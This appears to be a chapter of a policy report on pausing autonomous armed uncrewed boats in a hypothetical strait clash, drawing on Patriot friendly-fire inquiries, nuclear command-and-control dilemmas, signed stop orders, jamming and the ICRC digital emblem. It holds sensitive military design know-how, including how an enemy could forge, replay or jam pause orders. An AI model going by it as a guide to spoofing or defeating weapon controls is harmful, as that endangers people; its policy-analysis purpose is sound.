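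Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), gives a different sequence. One battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the command center, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, made the same mistake and concluded that it was under attack. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the command center ordered two missiles to be launched.

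The two versions could describe the same order, one by what the director intended and the other by its effect. They also differ on blame. Hawley says an Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight, while Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted. Both may be true, since a commander can reject a recommendation. Hawley thought the reprimand unfair and had long criticized the automatic mode, so his version deserves some caution, but he knew the system and the investigators well.

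Each version points to a different flaw in the pause. If Hawley is right, one word meant both "prepare" and "you may fire", and a false target was waiting in the computer when the pause ended. A separate command for firing would have prevented the shot, as would a rule that lifting a pause cancels every target the computer has already selected. If Central Command is right, the operators got their second look but treated a shared error as confirmation. They needed a different kind of evidence, such as information from the air controllers about which friendly aircraft were nearby.

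The first pause had been too easy to leave by mistake. The Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, then withdrew their authority to fire even in self-defense and required its own specific approval for each shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the new rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight, Hawley writes. Luckily, no more missiles came. By then, the batteries had destroyed all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles they had engaged, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004).

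### From holding fire to resuming

A could avoid both failures in the strait by settling the steps before a patrol. The first step is to detect the unexpected event, and A has to decide who may declare one. The breaker will catch a burst of firing, but an operator may notice something odd long before that. Any operator, however junior, should be able to start a pause, but only a few officers should be able to lift one, because on a peacetime patrol a needless pause does much less harm than a needless attack.

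A then has to choose how many boats hold fire. If one boat attacks a buoy, pausing only that boat leaves others running the same software, which may have the same fault. Pausing every boat with that software version is safer, and if A runs two versions on 50 boats each, half the fleet can still attack. An exchange of fire with B requires pausing the whole fleet, because the danger comes from how the two fleets react to each other. Since nobody knows the cause at this stage, it seems best to pause widely and release boats as evidence comes in. Holding fire should also include aborting munitions already in flight, if they can receive the order.

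Sensors and self-defense stay on during the pause. Pauses normally allow self-defense, but this carries a risk, because the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado was exercising that right. Patriot could reach an aircraft at nearly 18,000 feet, which is another reason to give the boats short-range guns.

Next, before anyone restarts or repairs anything, the boats should copy their data to storage that the weapon's software cannot alter. This data includes sensor records, the software version, the permissions they held and every message they received. Because a boat may sink, it should also immediately transmit a summary of the last minute. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that investigators of the Patriot incidents often had too little data to establish the exact causes.

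Finding the cause takes far longer than ten minutes. Britain published its summary of the Tornado inquiry 14 months after the loss, and Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18. The officers reviewing a pause therefore need narrower questions, such as whether the boat fired at something real, whether other boats would do the same, and whether B is still attacking. They should answer at least one of these with information the boat did not have. If they cannot explain the event in time, they can keep the suspect boats paused and consider whether to let the rest resume.

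The decision itself should go to a higher rank as the pause gets wider. One possible scheme uses the same ranks as the ladder of permissions:

| Scope of the pause | Typical reason | Who may lift it | What he needs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One boat | Damage or a faulty sensor | The officer on watch | A check of that boat's records |
| One software version | Similar errors on several boats | The fleet commander | An engineer's view of whether the fault is shared |
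| The whole fleet | An exchange of fire with B | The regional commander | A report from a source outside the fleet |
| The whole fleet, for the second time in a day | A renewed exchange | The government | An assessment of B's intentions |

Each officer needs a named deputy, because the officer may be asleep or out of reach when the boats stop. If nobody decides, the boats stay paused. As with the rate limit, an officer can order a particular attack during the pause, so the fleet can still respond to an invasion.

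The boats should resume in stages, after discarding every target they selected before or during the pause. Ten boats might then be allowed to attack, but only if an officer approves each shot. If nothing unexpected happens for half an hour, those ten could return fire on their own within a tight rate limit, and the rest could follow in larger groups. Arming a boat and permitting it to fire should require separate orders with names that nobody could confuse. If the breaker trips again, the procedure starts over and the decision passes to the next rank up.

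### Permissions that expire

Headquarters can pause a distant boat by ordering it to stop, but B may jam the order. If permission to attack expires unless headquarters keeps renewing it, A's officers can pause the boat by sending nothing. B can jam the renewals, but this only stops A's attacks. To prolong the attacks, B would have to forge a renewal, so each renewal should carry a cryptographic signature. It should also carry a serial number, so that the boat can reject an old renewal that B has recorded and sent again. Each boat should time the expiry with its own clock, because B could falsify the time signal from a satellite.

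How long a permission should last depends on how reliable the link is. Suppose headquarters renews each permission every second and the link loses one message in ten at random. If a permission lasts five seconds, it will expire after five lost messages in a row, which will happen about three times an hour across a fleet of 100 boats. With ten-second permissions, it would happen about once in three and a half years. But real losses come in bursts, for instance when waves block an antenna, so ten-second permissions would expire far more often than that.

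Longer permissions also take longer to end. If an officer notices the doubling exchange after ten seconds and immediately stops the renewals, A will have fired 85 munitions by the time five-second permissions run out, or at least 341 of its 400 by the time ten-second permissions do. The breaker on the boats would have stopped them after eight seconds, so expiring permissions work better as a backup if the breaker fails and as a way to keep the boats paused afterwards.

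If a computer sends the renewals, they show only that the link works. A could add a longer permission that depends on a person. The fleet commander might have to confirm every 30 minutes that the patrol may continue, and the computer would stop renewing if he didn't. He would make 48 confirmations a day for the whole fleet. If he had to confirm each boat separately, he would face 4,800 a day and would soon stop thinking about them.

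Once its permission expires, a boat that has lost contact should fall back on defensive fire and withdraw. Regaining contact should not restore the old permission. The boat should first send its records and check whether headquarters has ordered a pause in the meantime. An approval sent before the pause might arrive after it and be mistaken for permission to resume. Headquarters can prevent this by numbering each pause and having the boats ignore any approval that does not include the latest number.

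### How many reviewers the strait needs

So far, the strait example has involved one review at a time. If several boats report anomalies at once and each review takes ten minutes, the number of reviewers A needs depends on how long it can leave the last boat waiting. If all reviews must be finished within half an hour, each reviewer can handle three boats, so *k* boats need *k*/3 reviewers, rounded up.

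| Boats reporting at once | Reviewers needed to finish in 10 minutes | Reviewers needed to finish in 30 minutes | Time taken by three reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 10 minutes |
| 12 | 12 | 4 | 40 minutes |
| 30 | 30 | 10 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 100 | 100 | 34 | 5 hours 40 minutes |

When reports keep arriving, the average number of reviewers at work equals the number of reports per minute multiplied by the minutes each review takes. If each of the 100 boats reports an anomaly every two hours during a storm, and each review takes 10 minutes, the 50 reports an hour will occupy an average of 50/60 × 10 ≈ 8.3 reviewers. Eight reviewers would fall further behind every hour. Nine could keep up, but if reports arrive at random and reviews vary widely in length, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 11 minutes before a review starts. With twelve reviewers, the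 wait falls to about half a minute. Keeping twelve on duty around the clock takes about 50 people working 40 hours a week, a large staff for an uncrewed fleet.

Reports in a storm do not arrive independently, so the real queue would be worse than the formula suggests. But related reports also give A a way to save work. If twelve boats with the same software all mistake the same wave pattern for a vessel, one team can examine the common cause while the other reviewers deal with the rest. Reviewers could then mistake a real attack on one of the twelve for the known fault, so they should confirm that each boat's records fit the shared explanation before releasing that boat. The opposite error is also possible. In Central Command's account of the F/A-18, several posts wrongly agreed that a missile was coming.

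### When approval becomes a formality

A commander short of reviewers will be tempted to shorten the reviews. If three officers had to clear all 100 boats in ten minutes, with one officer reviewing each boat, they could spend 18 seconds per boat, slightly less than the Lavender operators often spent on a target. An officer can read the machine's recommendation in that time but can hardly check it against anything else. Horowitz and Scharre warn in their CNAS paper that competition may push militaries to remove people from decisions even when the militaries would rather keep them involved. Shortening reviews has much the same effect and is easier to overlook because an officer still gives the approval.

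Hawley saw this happen with Patriot. For about 20 years, US rules had required "positive human control" over such systems without clearly defining it. He writes that in practice this could mean little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". The general who asked for Hawley's help after the 2003 losses described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Operators have to stay alert through long periods when nothing happens, then grasp a complicated situation almost at once.

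Crews also need to know how common real threats are. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights, but its largely automatic procedures were suited to a heavy missile attack. The board called for more operator control. More control would help only if operators were better prepared than they were in 2003. The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications but did not make their training much longer, and Hawley found that crews still made similar mistakes in tests when events did not follow the script.

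More human control alone would not have prevented the friendly fire from the cruiser USS Gettysburg. On 22 December 2024, in the Red Sea, the ship fired two missiles at two friendly fighters within about a minute. One hit, forcing the crew to eject, and the other missed. The Navy's investigation concluded that the captain "had low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The Navy also blamed a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, Janes reports. This is a reason to give a second officer in the strait the explicit duty to object before anyone lifts a pause.

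In their Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law article, Brown, Gould and Hamilton expect that human intervention could sometimes aggravate a clash between machines. They point out that investors deepened the 2010 crash by selling as prices fell. An officer who has just watched B sink ten of his boats may want to resume for reasons unrelated to the fault under review. The scheme above therefore puts a commander further from the fighting in charge of a fleet-wide pause.

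Inquiries like these examine failures, so they cannot show how often reviewers judge correctly. A's own records would not show it either. If A used a single trigger as error-prone as the one considered earlier, fewer than one pause in 250 would have a real cause. An officer who lifted every pause without checking it would therefore be right more than 99 percent of the time, and his record would look excellent until the first real exchange.

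A can test its reviewers with staged events in which they should refuse to resume. The drills should arrive through the same screens and at the same pace as real reports, with the boats' weapons locked. If reviewers refuse in all of 20 such drills, A can be 95 percent confident that they would miss fewer than about 14 percent of similar cases. Sixty drills without a miss would lower that figure to about 5 percent. A should also run drills that simulate real attacks in which refusing to resume would lose the fleet, because reviewers who learn that "no" is always the safe answer are not exercising judgment either. Hawley makes a similar point about Patriot operators, who may be overwhelmed in a mass missile attack if they distrust the machine and check every shot.

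## Two ways to fail: missing a needed pause and pausing when deceived

A missed pause occurs when a force fails to stop even though it needs to or has been ordered to. A false pause is an unnecessary stop triggered by an error or an enemy's deception. Many design measures that prevent one make the other more likely. Governments have faced a similar trade-off with nuclear weapons since the 1950s.

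### The always/never dilemma

War on the Rocks credits the political scientist Peter Feaver with naming the "always/never" dilemma, in which nuclear weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it and never otherwise. *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, his 2017 testimony to a US Senate committee, explains why both requirements matter. An enemy who thinks a first strike could disable the arsenal has a strong incentive to strike early in a crisis, while a single accidental or unauthorized explosion might lead to a nuclear war. Measures that help meet one requirement can make the other harder to meet.

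Coded locks serve the "never" half. In June 1962 President Kennedy decided to fit them to all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those held by American forces. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No 160* (1962) includes advice from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. The main type of lock kept a weapon inoperable until it received a preset number. Wiesner thought this would probably stop a psychotic individual and would deter troops from using a weapon without permission, but could not guarantee that a weapon would stay useless after an organized group seized it.

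How much a lock reduced readiness depended on who held the number that opened it. If a distant headquarters held it, the headquarters would have to get it to the unit in time. Wiesner noted that the American officer guarding the weapon could hold it instead, which would leave the weapon as ready as it was without a lock. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, worried about the first arrangement. At a closed hearing that September, recorded by the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), he accepted that locks were useful in some places. But he did not want American forces to find their weapons "inoperative because of destruction of a headquarters" or a communications failure.

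A code also protects nothing if everyone knows it. Blair (2015), a former launch officer, writes that until 1977 Minuteman crews unlocked their missiles with a panel permanently set to eight zeros. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair's evidence seems stronger, because he cites a 1973 manual that gives the eight zeros as the normal setting and a launch checklist with no step for entering anything else. *The secret code is 00000000* (Bellovin, 2004), a reply to an earlier note by Blair, points out that the panel was a launch control and not a lock inside the warhead. The zeros did not surprise Bellovin, since the Pentagon was very worried that a faulty lock or procedure would prevent use.

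Delegation serves the "always" half. President Eisenhower authorized a few senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to consult him or no way to reach him. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, report that up to seven commanders had launch authority at some time between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. Delegation cannot work if only Washington holds the code that unlocks the weapons. Everyone below the commander must accept his order as genuine, so they could not tell if he was abusing his authority.

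Eisenhower tried to contain this risk with careful wording. According to *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001), he did not want commanders to assume the authority "through accident or misinformation", and their authority lapsed as soon as they could reach the president or his successor. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* let that commander presume an attack on the United States only after he had established that communications were impossible. But contact can fail for ordinary reasons. According to the encyclopedia article *Pre delegation authority*, the link between Washington and the Pacific headquarters in Hawaii regularly went down, so Admiral Harry Felt had launch authority for part of every day. He also delegated it to the next level of command.

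### The same dilemma for a pause

A's boats should always stop when headquarters orders them to or when a real runaway exchange trips the breaker, but B should never be able to stop them by forging the order or staging the conditions that trip the breaker.

Locks and delegation then have the opposite effects. Requiring a code before a boat will stop makes it harder for B to forge a stop order, but the boat may fail to act on a genuine one. Letting many people stop the fleet makes a missed pause less likely, but gives B more people to deceive. The default also changes, because a locked nuclear weapon does nothing if its code never arrives, whereas a boat with permission to return fire will keep firing if the stop order never arrives, unless its designers arranged otherwise.

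Rocket engineers already build a similar mechanism, the flight termination system, which destroys a rocket or shuts down its engines if the rocket endangers people on the ground. US regulations, reproduced by CustomsMobile, set separate limits on missed stops and false stops for the equipment that sends the command. Its predicted reliability must be 0.999 at 95 percent confidence, and the chance of its sending a false stop during a flight must be below one in 10 million. A missed stop matters only on a flight that has gone wrong, so the 10,000-fold gap between these limits does not mean that regulators consider a false stop 10,000 times worse.

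A could set two such limits for its boats but thoroughly test only one. About 3,000 trials without a failure would demonstrate 0.999 reliability at that confidence. The limit on false stops would take about 30 million such trials to demonstrate, and an enemy trying to cause a false stop does not behave like a random fault.

False stops also happen without an enemy. NASA's *Inadvertent Activation of a Flight Termination System on an Army Owned Missile* (2001) describes how a false command destroyed a missile about 55 seconds into its flight, while operators were transferring control from a ground transmitter to an airborne one.

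### Strict or loose authentication

That accident and the false termination of a Global Hawk drone led to a program for encrypted stop commands, according to *Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)*. A's boats could likewise reject any stop order without a valid digital signature, so that B couldn't stop the fleet with just a radio transmitter. But a boat would then also reject a genuine order if it had missed the latest change of keys or if jamming had corrupted the message.

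A signature does not help if B gets inside A's headquarters, because B could then disarm all 100 boats with a single false "stop" that carries a genuine signature. According to Defense One, an enemy has to replicate a remotely piloted vehicle's controls to hijack it, but only has to alter the higher-level instructions of an autonomous one.

A could also have each boat hold its attacks for 15 seconds when it receives a stop order it cannot verify, ask for confirmation, and carry on if none comes. If each boat paused this way only once an hour, B's forgeries could stop it for at most 15 seconds an hour. A genuine order with an outdated key would still interrupt most of the doubling exchange.

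### One person or several

Suppose each officer watching the strait misses 10 percent of real runaway exchanges and wrongly orders a pause in 1 percent of harmless incidents. If their errors are independent, the rule for combining their judgments greatly affects how often the group makes each kind of error.

| Who must order the pause | Real exchanges missed | Harmless incidents that cause a pause |
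|---|---|---|
| One officer, working alone | 10% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 0.1% | 3% |
| All three | 27% | 0.0001% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| Either of two pairs, if both members agree | 3.6% | 0.02% |

Requiring any two of three officers to agree on a pause makes both missed pauses and pauses caused by deception less likely than relying on one officer, but waiting for a second officer takes time. If all three watch the same screen, their errors will not be fully independent.

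The two pairs follow a principle that NASA (2023) applies to flight termination on crewed rockets. A second termination unit can do the job if the first fails to work, but it might also go off by mistake. Each unit therefore needs its own protection against false commands.

The United States requires several people to launch nuclear missiles. According to Air Force Global Strike Command, a launch needs both the codes and a "launch vote" from missile crews of two. On a peacetime patrol, by contrast, any one operator should be able to stop the boats. In wartime, B has more to gain from deceiving an officer, so although any one officer could still pause the fleet for a minute, a second would have to agree to extend the pause.

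### When contact is lost

A boat that loses contact can stop, like a weapon that stays locked without a code, or carry on, like a commander with delegated authority. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that a human fail-safe is weakest in the conditions where autonomy is most useful, including a lack of communications.

Even heavily protected links can fail. Time's *Could Terrorists Launch America's Nuclear Missiles?* reports that a squadron of 50 American nuclear missiles lost computer contact with its controllers for 45 minutes one October. A similar fault in the strait would leave half of A's fleet either unable to attack or unable to receive an order to stop.

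Feaver and Geers think the case for delegation is much stronger for defensive weapons, because these weapons have little time to act and their misuse may do less harm. This is another reason to let a boat that loses contact fall back on defensive fire.

Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute, focuses on what happens when contact returns. He proposes that a weapon lose permissions immediately when the evidence for them fails, but regain them slowly. If A's boats could attack again at the first clear signal, B could switch their attacks on and off by pulsing its jammer. Oktenli would require persistent evidence, independent confirmation or new operator input before restoring permissions.

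He also considers the objection that an enemy will then jam continuously to create a sanctuary. He answers that the weapon should lose only the permissions whose supporting evidence has failed, so it can still navigate, track targets and relay data. This would make jamming less damaging to A, but B would still have an area safe from A's unsupervised attacks.

### When a pause is worth its cost

Let *q* be the probability that an alarm is real, *E* the cost of a needless pause and *R* the cost of a runaway exchange. If A pauses, it risks paying *E* for nothing, with probability 1 − *q*. If it does not pause, it risks paying *R*, with probability *q*. Pausing has the lower expected cost when *qR* > (1 − *q*)*E*, which is the same as

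*q* > *E*/(*E* + *R*).

If a runaway exchange is nine times as bad as a needless pause, A should pause when the alarm has more than a 10 percent chance of being real. If it is 999 times as bad, that threshold falls to 0.1 percent.

The single trigger considered earlier gave about 263 false pauses for each real event and caught 99 percent of real events. Pausing on its alarms is worthwhile only if *R* exceeds roughly 266 times *E*. That threshold holds only if a pause prevents the whole loss. If A's pause ended only half of real exchanges, because B's boats sometimes kept attacking, *R* would have to exceed about 531 times *E*.

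*E* is hard to estimate because it depends mostly on rare disasters. Suppose A usually loses nothing in a false pause, but one in 1,000 lets B sink 50 boats. *E* is then 0.05 boats on average, and the breaker is worthwhile if A would lose more than about 13 boats in a runaway exchange. If B can exploit one false pause in 100, *E* is 0.5 boats, and A would have to lose about 133 in the exchange, more than it has. B can also choose when to stage a trigger, so A could learn little from a record of accidental pauses about how much it would lose in a staged one.

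*R* is even less certain, because it includes the chance that a clash between uncrewed boats becomes a war, and nobody has observed such a flash war. If A's government thought that chance was 1 percent, and considered such a war as bad as losing 100,000 boats, it would add 1,000 boats to *R*. That guess would outweigh everything A knows about its fleet. But a false pause might also lead to a war, by tempting B to seize something A would fight to recover, so A should count the risk of war on both sides of the comparison.

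A can still use the rule without exact figures by working out the value of *R* at which its decision would change and checking whether any plausible estimate falls on the other side. The rule also supports a higher threshold during an invasion than on a peacetime patrol, because *E* is larger and a pause is less likely to end the fighting. Feaver likewise finds that the best balance for nuclear weapons depends on technology and the strategic situation.

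### Reducing both errors

More time to decide reduces both errors. Feaver thinks the best nuclear reforms would give the president and his advisers longer to deliberate without making the arsenal unusable. *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (Winnefeld, 2019) proposes an option to delay the response to a nuclear attack. A's rate limit similarly gives its officers time, but it must be loose enough for A to defend itself.

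Sending a stop order by several routes makes a missed pause less likely. If each copy has a one in ten chance of getting lost, three independent copies will all get lost only one time in a thousand. The extra routes don't make the order easier to forge, because every boat can still require a valid signature.

Requiring two triggers mainly reduces false pauses. In the earlier case with some shared causes, it cut the number of false pauses in five years from 263 to 2.6 but doubled the share of events missed to about 2 percent. With two triggers, pausing is worthwhile if *R* exceeds about 2.7 times *E*. A single trigger would be better only if *R* were more than about 26,000 times *E*, because only then would the extra missed events outweigh the avoided false pauses.

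A should also minimize the harm from each needless pause by keeping pauses short and leaving point defense on. This gives commanders less reason to get around the breaker. Feaver describes a "paradox of control", in which tight restrictions from above encourage subordinates to invent work-arounds that their superiors may not know about. A commander who has lost boats to false pauses might raise the threshold without telling headquarters, which would go on relying on a breaker that no longer worked.

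Regular tests would help reveal this. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* describes how the US military estimates the probability that nuclear crews will receive a valid order and carry it out. A could make a similar estimate by sending its boats genuine stop orders without warning during exercises and counting how many stop. It should also include forged orders and staged triggers, and count how many boats stop in response to those.

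## How opposing forces could signal a stand-down to each other

The pauses described so far stop only A's boats. To stop both fleets, A must also tell B that it is pausing, and B must recognize the message, believe it and pause too. A doesn't need to signal if B's boats only return fire, but it does if they attack any hostile vessel within reach, or if B's officers are preparing a larger reply because they don't know that A has stopped.

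### A stand-down, step by step

Suppose one of A's boats fires by mistake at exactly 2 p.m., and A's breaker stops the fleet's attacks eight seconds later. A's headquarters then automatically offers B a mutual pause from 20 seconds after 2 p.m. until 2:15.

| Step | In the strait | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | A broadcasts the terms | Jamming blocks the broadcast |
| Authentication | B's computers check that A sent the offer and that it is new | Another state forges an offer or replays an old one |
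| Acknowledgement | B replies that it accepts the same terms | The reply gets lost |
| Start time | Both fleets stop launching attacks 20 seconds after 2 p.m. | Their clocks disagree |
| Scope | The terms cover uncrewed boats in the strait and still allow point defense | B thinks they also cover aircraft |
| Observation | Each side watches for launches and for boats coming closer | A stray shot looks deliberate |
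| Expiry | The pause ends at 2:15 unless both sides renew it | Only one side receives the renewal |
| Resumption | Officers on each side decide whether their boats may attack again | A boat treats the expiry as permission to fire |

A later start would leave more time to repeat and check the offer, but also more time for B to attack boats that have already stopped. The ban should apply to launches rather than hits, because a munition that B fired just before the start might arrive several seconds after it. A can work out from the munition's radar track roughly when B fired it.

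The expiry is probably the riskiest step. If both fleets may fire again at 2:15, each has a reason to fire at 2:14, much as traders rush to sell before a halt. The deadline should therefore end only each side's promise to the other to hold fire. A's boats would stay paused until an officer re-authorized them, and the terms should require the same of B's.

B should treat A's offer as information, never as a command. B's computers would check the offer and then follow rules B wrote. B should assume A will learn those rules, because an enemy may provoke a machine just to see how it reacts. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) calls this collecting "stimulative intelligence", and a false offer would be one way to collect it.

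### The two generals problem

B's acknowledgement can't assure both sides that they have agreed to stop. Computer scientists call this difficulty the two generals problem. Two generals on opposite sides of a valley will win only if they attack together, and the enemy between them may capture any messenger. In the strait, A doesn't know whether its offer arrived until it receives B's reply. B doesn't know whether that reply arrived, so B may be stopping alone. A can confirm the reply, but then A can't be sure that the confirmation arrived.

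If any message might be lost, sending more messages can't guarantee that both sides stand down together. Suppose some exchange guaranteed that the two sides always act alike, and that both stop when every message arrives. In the shortest such exchange, the sender of the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so the sender must stop either way. Since the two sides always act alike, the receiver must also stop either way. They could therefore leave out the last message, which contradicts the assumption that the exchange was the shortest. The guarantee is possible only if both sides would stop without exchanging any messages.

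The two governments could use that exception in peacetime by agreeing face to face that, in any clash, their uncrewed boats will stop attacking for the first minute of every quarter hour. Both fleets would then pause on schedule even if no message got through. The doubling exchange would probably be over before the next pause, but in a fight lasting hours, commanders would get four chances an hour to see whether the other side wanted to stop. Extending a pause would again require a message that might get lost.

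A fixed start time also helps with an offer made during the fighting, because A can repeat the offer until then. Suppose each side sends its message three times and, as with A's stop orders, all three copies are lost about once in a thousand times. Suppose also that B stops when it receives the offer. If A stops only when it receives B's reply, B will occasionally stop alone because the reply was lost. If A stops regardless, as its breaker already makes it do, A will occasionally stop alone because the offer was lost.

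But a jammer can choose which messages to block. A third state that wanted the fleets to keep fighting could let the offer through and block every reply. If neither side wants to risk stopping alone, they can use a secret number to make it harder for the jammer to get only one of them to stop. A picks a number from 1 to 10 at random and includes it in the offer, encrypted so that only B can read it. The two then take turns sending messages, eleven in all, and each replies only if the previous message arrived. A side stops only if it knows that at least the secret number of messages got through.

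If the jammer cuts the link after the fourth message, the receiver of that message knows that four arrived, but its sender knows only that three did. The two sides act differently only if the secret number is exactly four, which has a one in ten chance. With 101 messages and a secret number up to 100, the chance falls to one in a hundred, but adding more messages never reduces it to zero.

Each side can also watch whether the other is still firing. A can see this even if B's reply is jammed. If B's boats were attacking every few seconds and then launch nothing for a minute, A has good evidence that B has stopped, though B might also have run out of munitions or be waiting for a better shot. This signal requires one side to stop first and risk that the other keeps firing.

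### Radio, lights, hotlines and third parties

| Channel | Time to deliver a message | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio broadcast | Under a second | Reaches every boat in range | Jamming |
| Lights and markings | Under a second, if a camera has the boat in view | Need no radio link | Bad weather, and anyone can copy them |
| Commanders' hotline | Minutes | People can explain and ask questions | The other side may not answer |
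| Third party that relays and monitors | Seconds to minutes | Both sides get the same record | Both must trust it |

Radio is the only one of these channels that could carry detailed terms to a whole fleet within seconds, but each side's boats must be able to receive the other's signals. In *Uncrewed but Confident*, Shugart (2024), a retired US submarine officer, points out that uncrewed craft may lack equipment for the usual frequencies. He also finds that a 2014 US–Chinese memorandum on encounters at sea appears to exclude uncrewed warships and gives no guidance on jamming their control links. He recommends agreeing on working frequencies and on not blinding the other side's sensors.

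For a stand-down, a light that means "this boat is not attacking" would be easier to understand and check than one that shows the boat's level of autonomy. In their CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre suggest that paint, lights, flags or radio broadcasts could show how autonomous a craft is, much as a fighter pilot tips a wing to show the missiles beneath it. Unlike the missiles, though, a marking can be false. Levels of autonomy are also hard to define, and even operators have misunderstood their own systems. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a signal people trust but misunderstand could be at least as dangerous as no signal.

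A hotline is too slow to start a pause in the strait, but if the line is already in use, commanders could use it during those fifteen minutes to explain the first shot and agree on an extension. Shugart wrote in 2024 that China had often rebuffed American efforts to restore military links, apparently because it saw such links as a reward for less hostile behavior. He thought China also wanted American forces to feel at risk near its coast. A government with that aim may not answer when a call would help most.

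A third party could act as a relay, giving the two fleets another route for their messages and keeping a timestamped record of each one. This doesn't solve the two generals problem, because the links to the relay can fail too. The relay could also withhold an offer, although it couldn't alter a signed one without invalidating the signature.

Monitoring would be harder than relaying. From 2014 to 2022, observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe used patrols, cameras and drones to watch the front line in eastern Ukraine. Their daily reports helped diplomats but would come far too late in a clash between boats. An automated monitor in the strait would have to detect each launch, work out whose boat fired and tell an attack from point defense within seconds, possibly while being jammed. No such monitor appears to be in service.

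### Checking an enemy's message without sharing a secret

A shared password would work badly between enemies because each side would have to store it in every boat that receives offers, and anyone who captured one boat could then forge messages from either side. Public-key signatures avoid this because signing a message requires one number and checking the signature requires a different one, so these boats need to store only the number for checking.

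In a toy example, A publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. To sign the message "4", A raises 4 to the seventh power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To check it, B raises 16 to the third power, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the message. Anyone could work out the secret number from numbers this small, so real systems use much larger ones.

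A and B could exchange their public numbers at a meeting in peacetime. These don't have to be secret, but each side must be sure it has the other's real ones. Every offer should carry a serial number, as A's renewals to its own boats do, so that nobody can replay an old one. A should keep its secret number at headquarters so that B can't get it by capturing a boat. A signature shows who sent an offer, but A could still sign one it didn't intend to keep, regardless of how the law of war treats such deception.

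### The Red Cross's digital emblem

The nearest working model is the digital emblem, a machine-readable marker that identifies the computers and networks of hospitals and aid organizations as legally protected. The ICRC began the project in 2020. According to its *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*, it chose a design called the Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM) after nearly four years of consultations. Linker (2026), ADEM's lead designer, explains in *The Digital Emblem* that, unlike most security systems, which serve the people their owners want to let in, ADEM is for the people its owners want to keep out. It works only if attackers choose to check it, so checking must not put their own operations at risk.

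D'Cunha and Vignati, who advise the ICRC on law and technology, describe two features that a stand-down signal could copy. No central body controls the emblem, so each competent authority decides when to display it. An attacker can also check the emblem without alerting its bearer, just as a pilot can see a red cross on a roof without anyone inside knowing. In the strait, B's boats could check A's broadcast by listening, without giving away their positions. An acknowledgement from a boat would reveal its position, so B should reply from headquarters.

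Swissinfo's *Inside Geneva's Summer Profiles* reports that the ICRC's Philippe Stoll expects machines to be increasingly on both sides of a cyberattack, and the attacking machine to be able to understand the certificate. He accepts that attackers can ignore the emblem, but explains in Swissinfo's *How do the Geneva conventions work in a cyber war?* that the aim is to stop them from claiming afterwards that they didn't know. A signed offer would do less in the strait, because B could still say that jamming had blocked it unless B had sent its own signed reply.

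Linker reports that a prototype of the digital emblem, developed at ETH Zurich, had its first test with NATO in a 2025 military exercise. The ICRC presented the prototype at the physics laboratory CERN on 9 July 2026. Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* reports that several national Red Cross societies had also tested it by then, and that the next phase of testing and refinement will take several years. These tests can show whether attackers' software reads the emblem correctly, but not whether attackers will respect it in a war. On 2 November 2026, a conference in Wuzhen, China, presented the emblem as one of its outstanding projects, according to the ICRC's *The Digital Emblem* (2026).

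Technical standards will take longer. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes standards for the internet, has a working group on digital emblems. The IETF announced that the group must complete a list of requirements, then an architecture, then a protocol. The group was due to begin its final review of the requirements in November 2025, but in July 2026 *Digital Emblems* (Linker, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026) still presented them as a draft.

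The group's charter, in IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)*, recognizes that emblems can also rest on "other laws, agreements, or standards", which might one day include an agreement between two governments on a stand-down marker. But Ermert's *DIEM* reports that a dispute over who should be allowed to use the emblems delayed the start of the group's work. Letting armed forces use them in the middle of a fight would be much more contentious.

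A stand-down signal also has different design requirements from the emblem. Unlike a hospital, whose protected status usually lasts, a boat may pause and resume within minutes, and it remains an armed warship throughout. The planned protocol relies on the internet's address system, which boats under jamming may be unable to reach. A and B could borrow the emblem's signatures and its method of silent checking, but they would need their own way to deliver the message.

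### Notices for boats out of control

Even a genuine agreement may not reach every boat. During partial ceasefires in the Russia–Ukraine war, orders to stop reached units unevenly, and a boat that has lost its radio link won't receive one at all. Horowitz and Scharre warn that leaders' inability to recall such systems may undermine truce talks and prolong the conflict. A shot fired during the pause might mean that a boat missed the order or that its government changed its mind.

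Shugart proposes that states agree on a way to tell each other that an uncrewed craft has "gone rogue" and is no longer under effective control. In the strait, A's notice could identify the boat and give its last known position, how many munitions it has left and when its permission to attack expires. B's officers would then have a reason not to treat one shot from the boat as the end of the pause.

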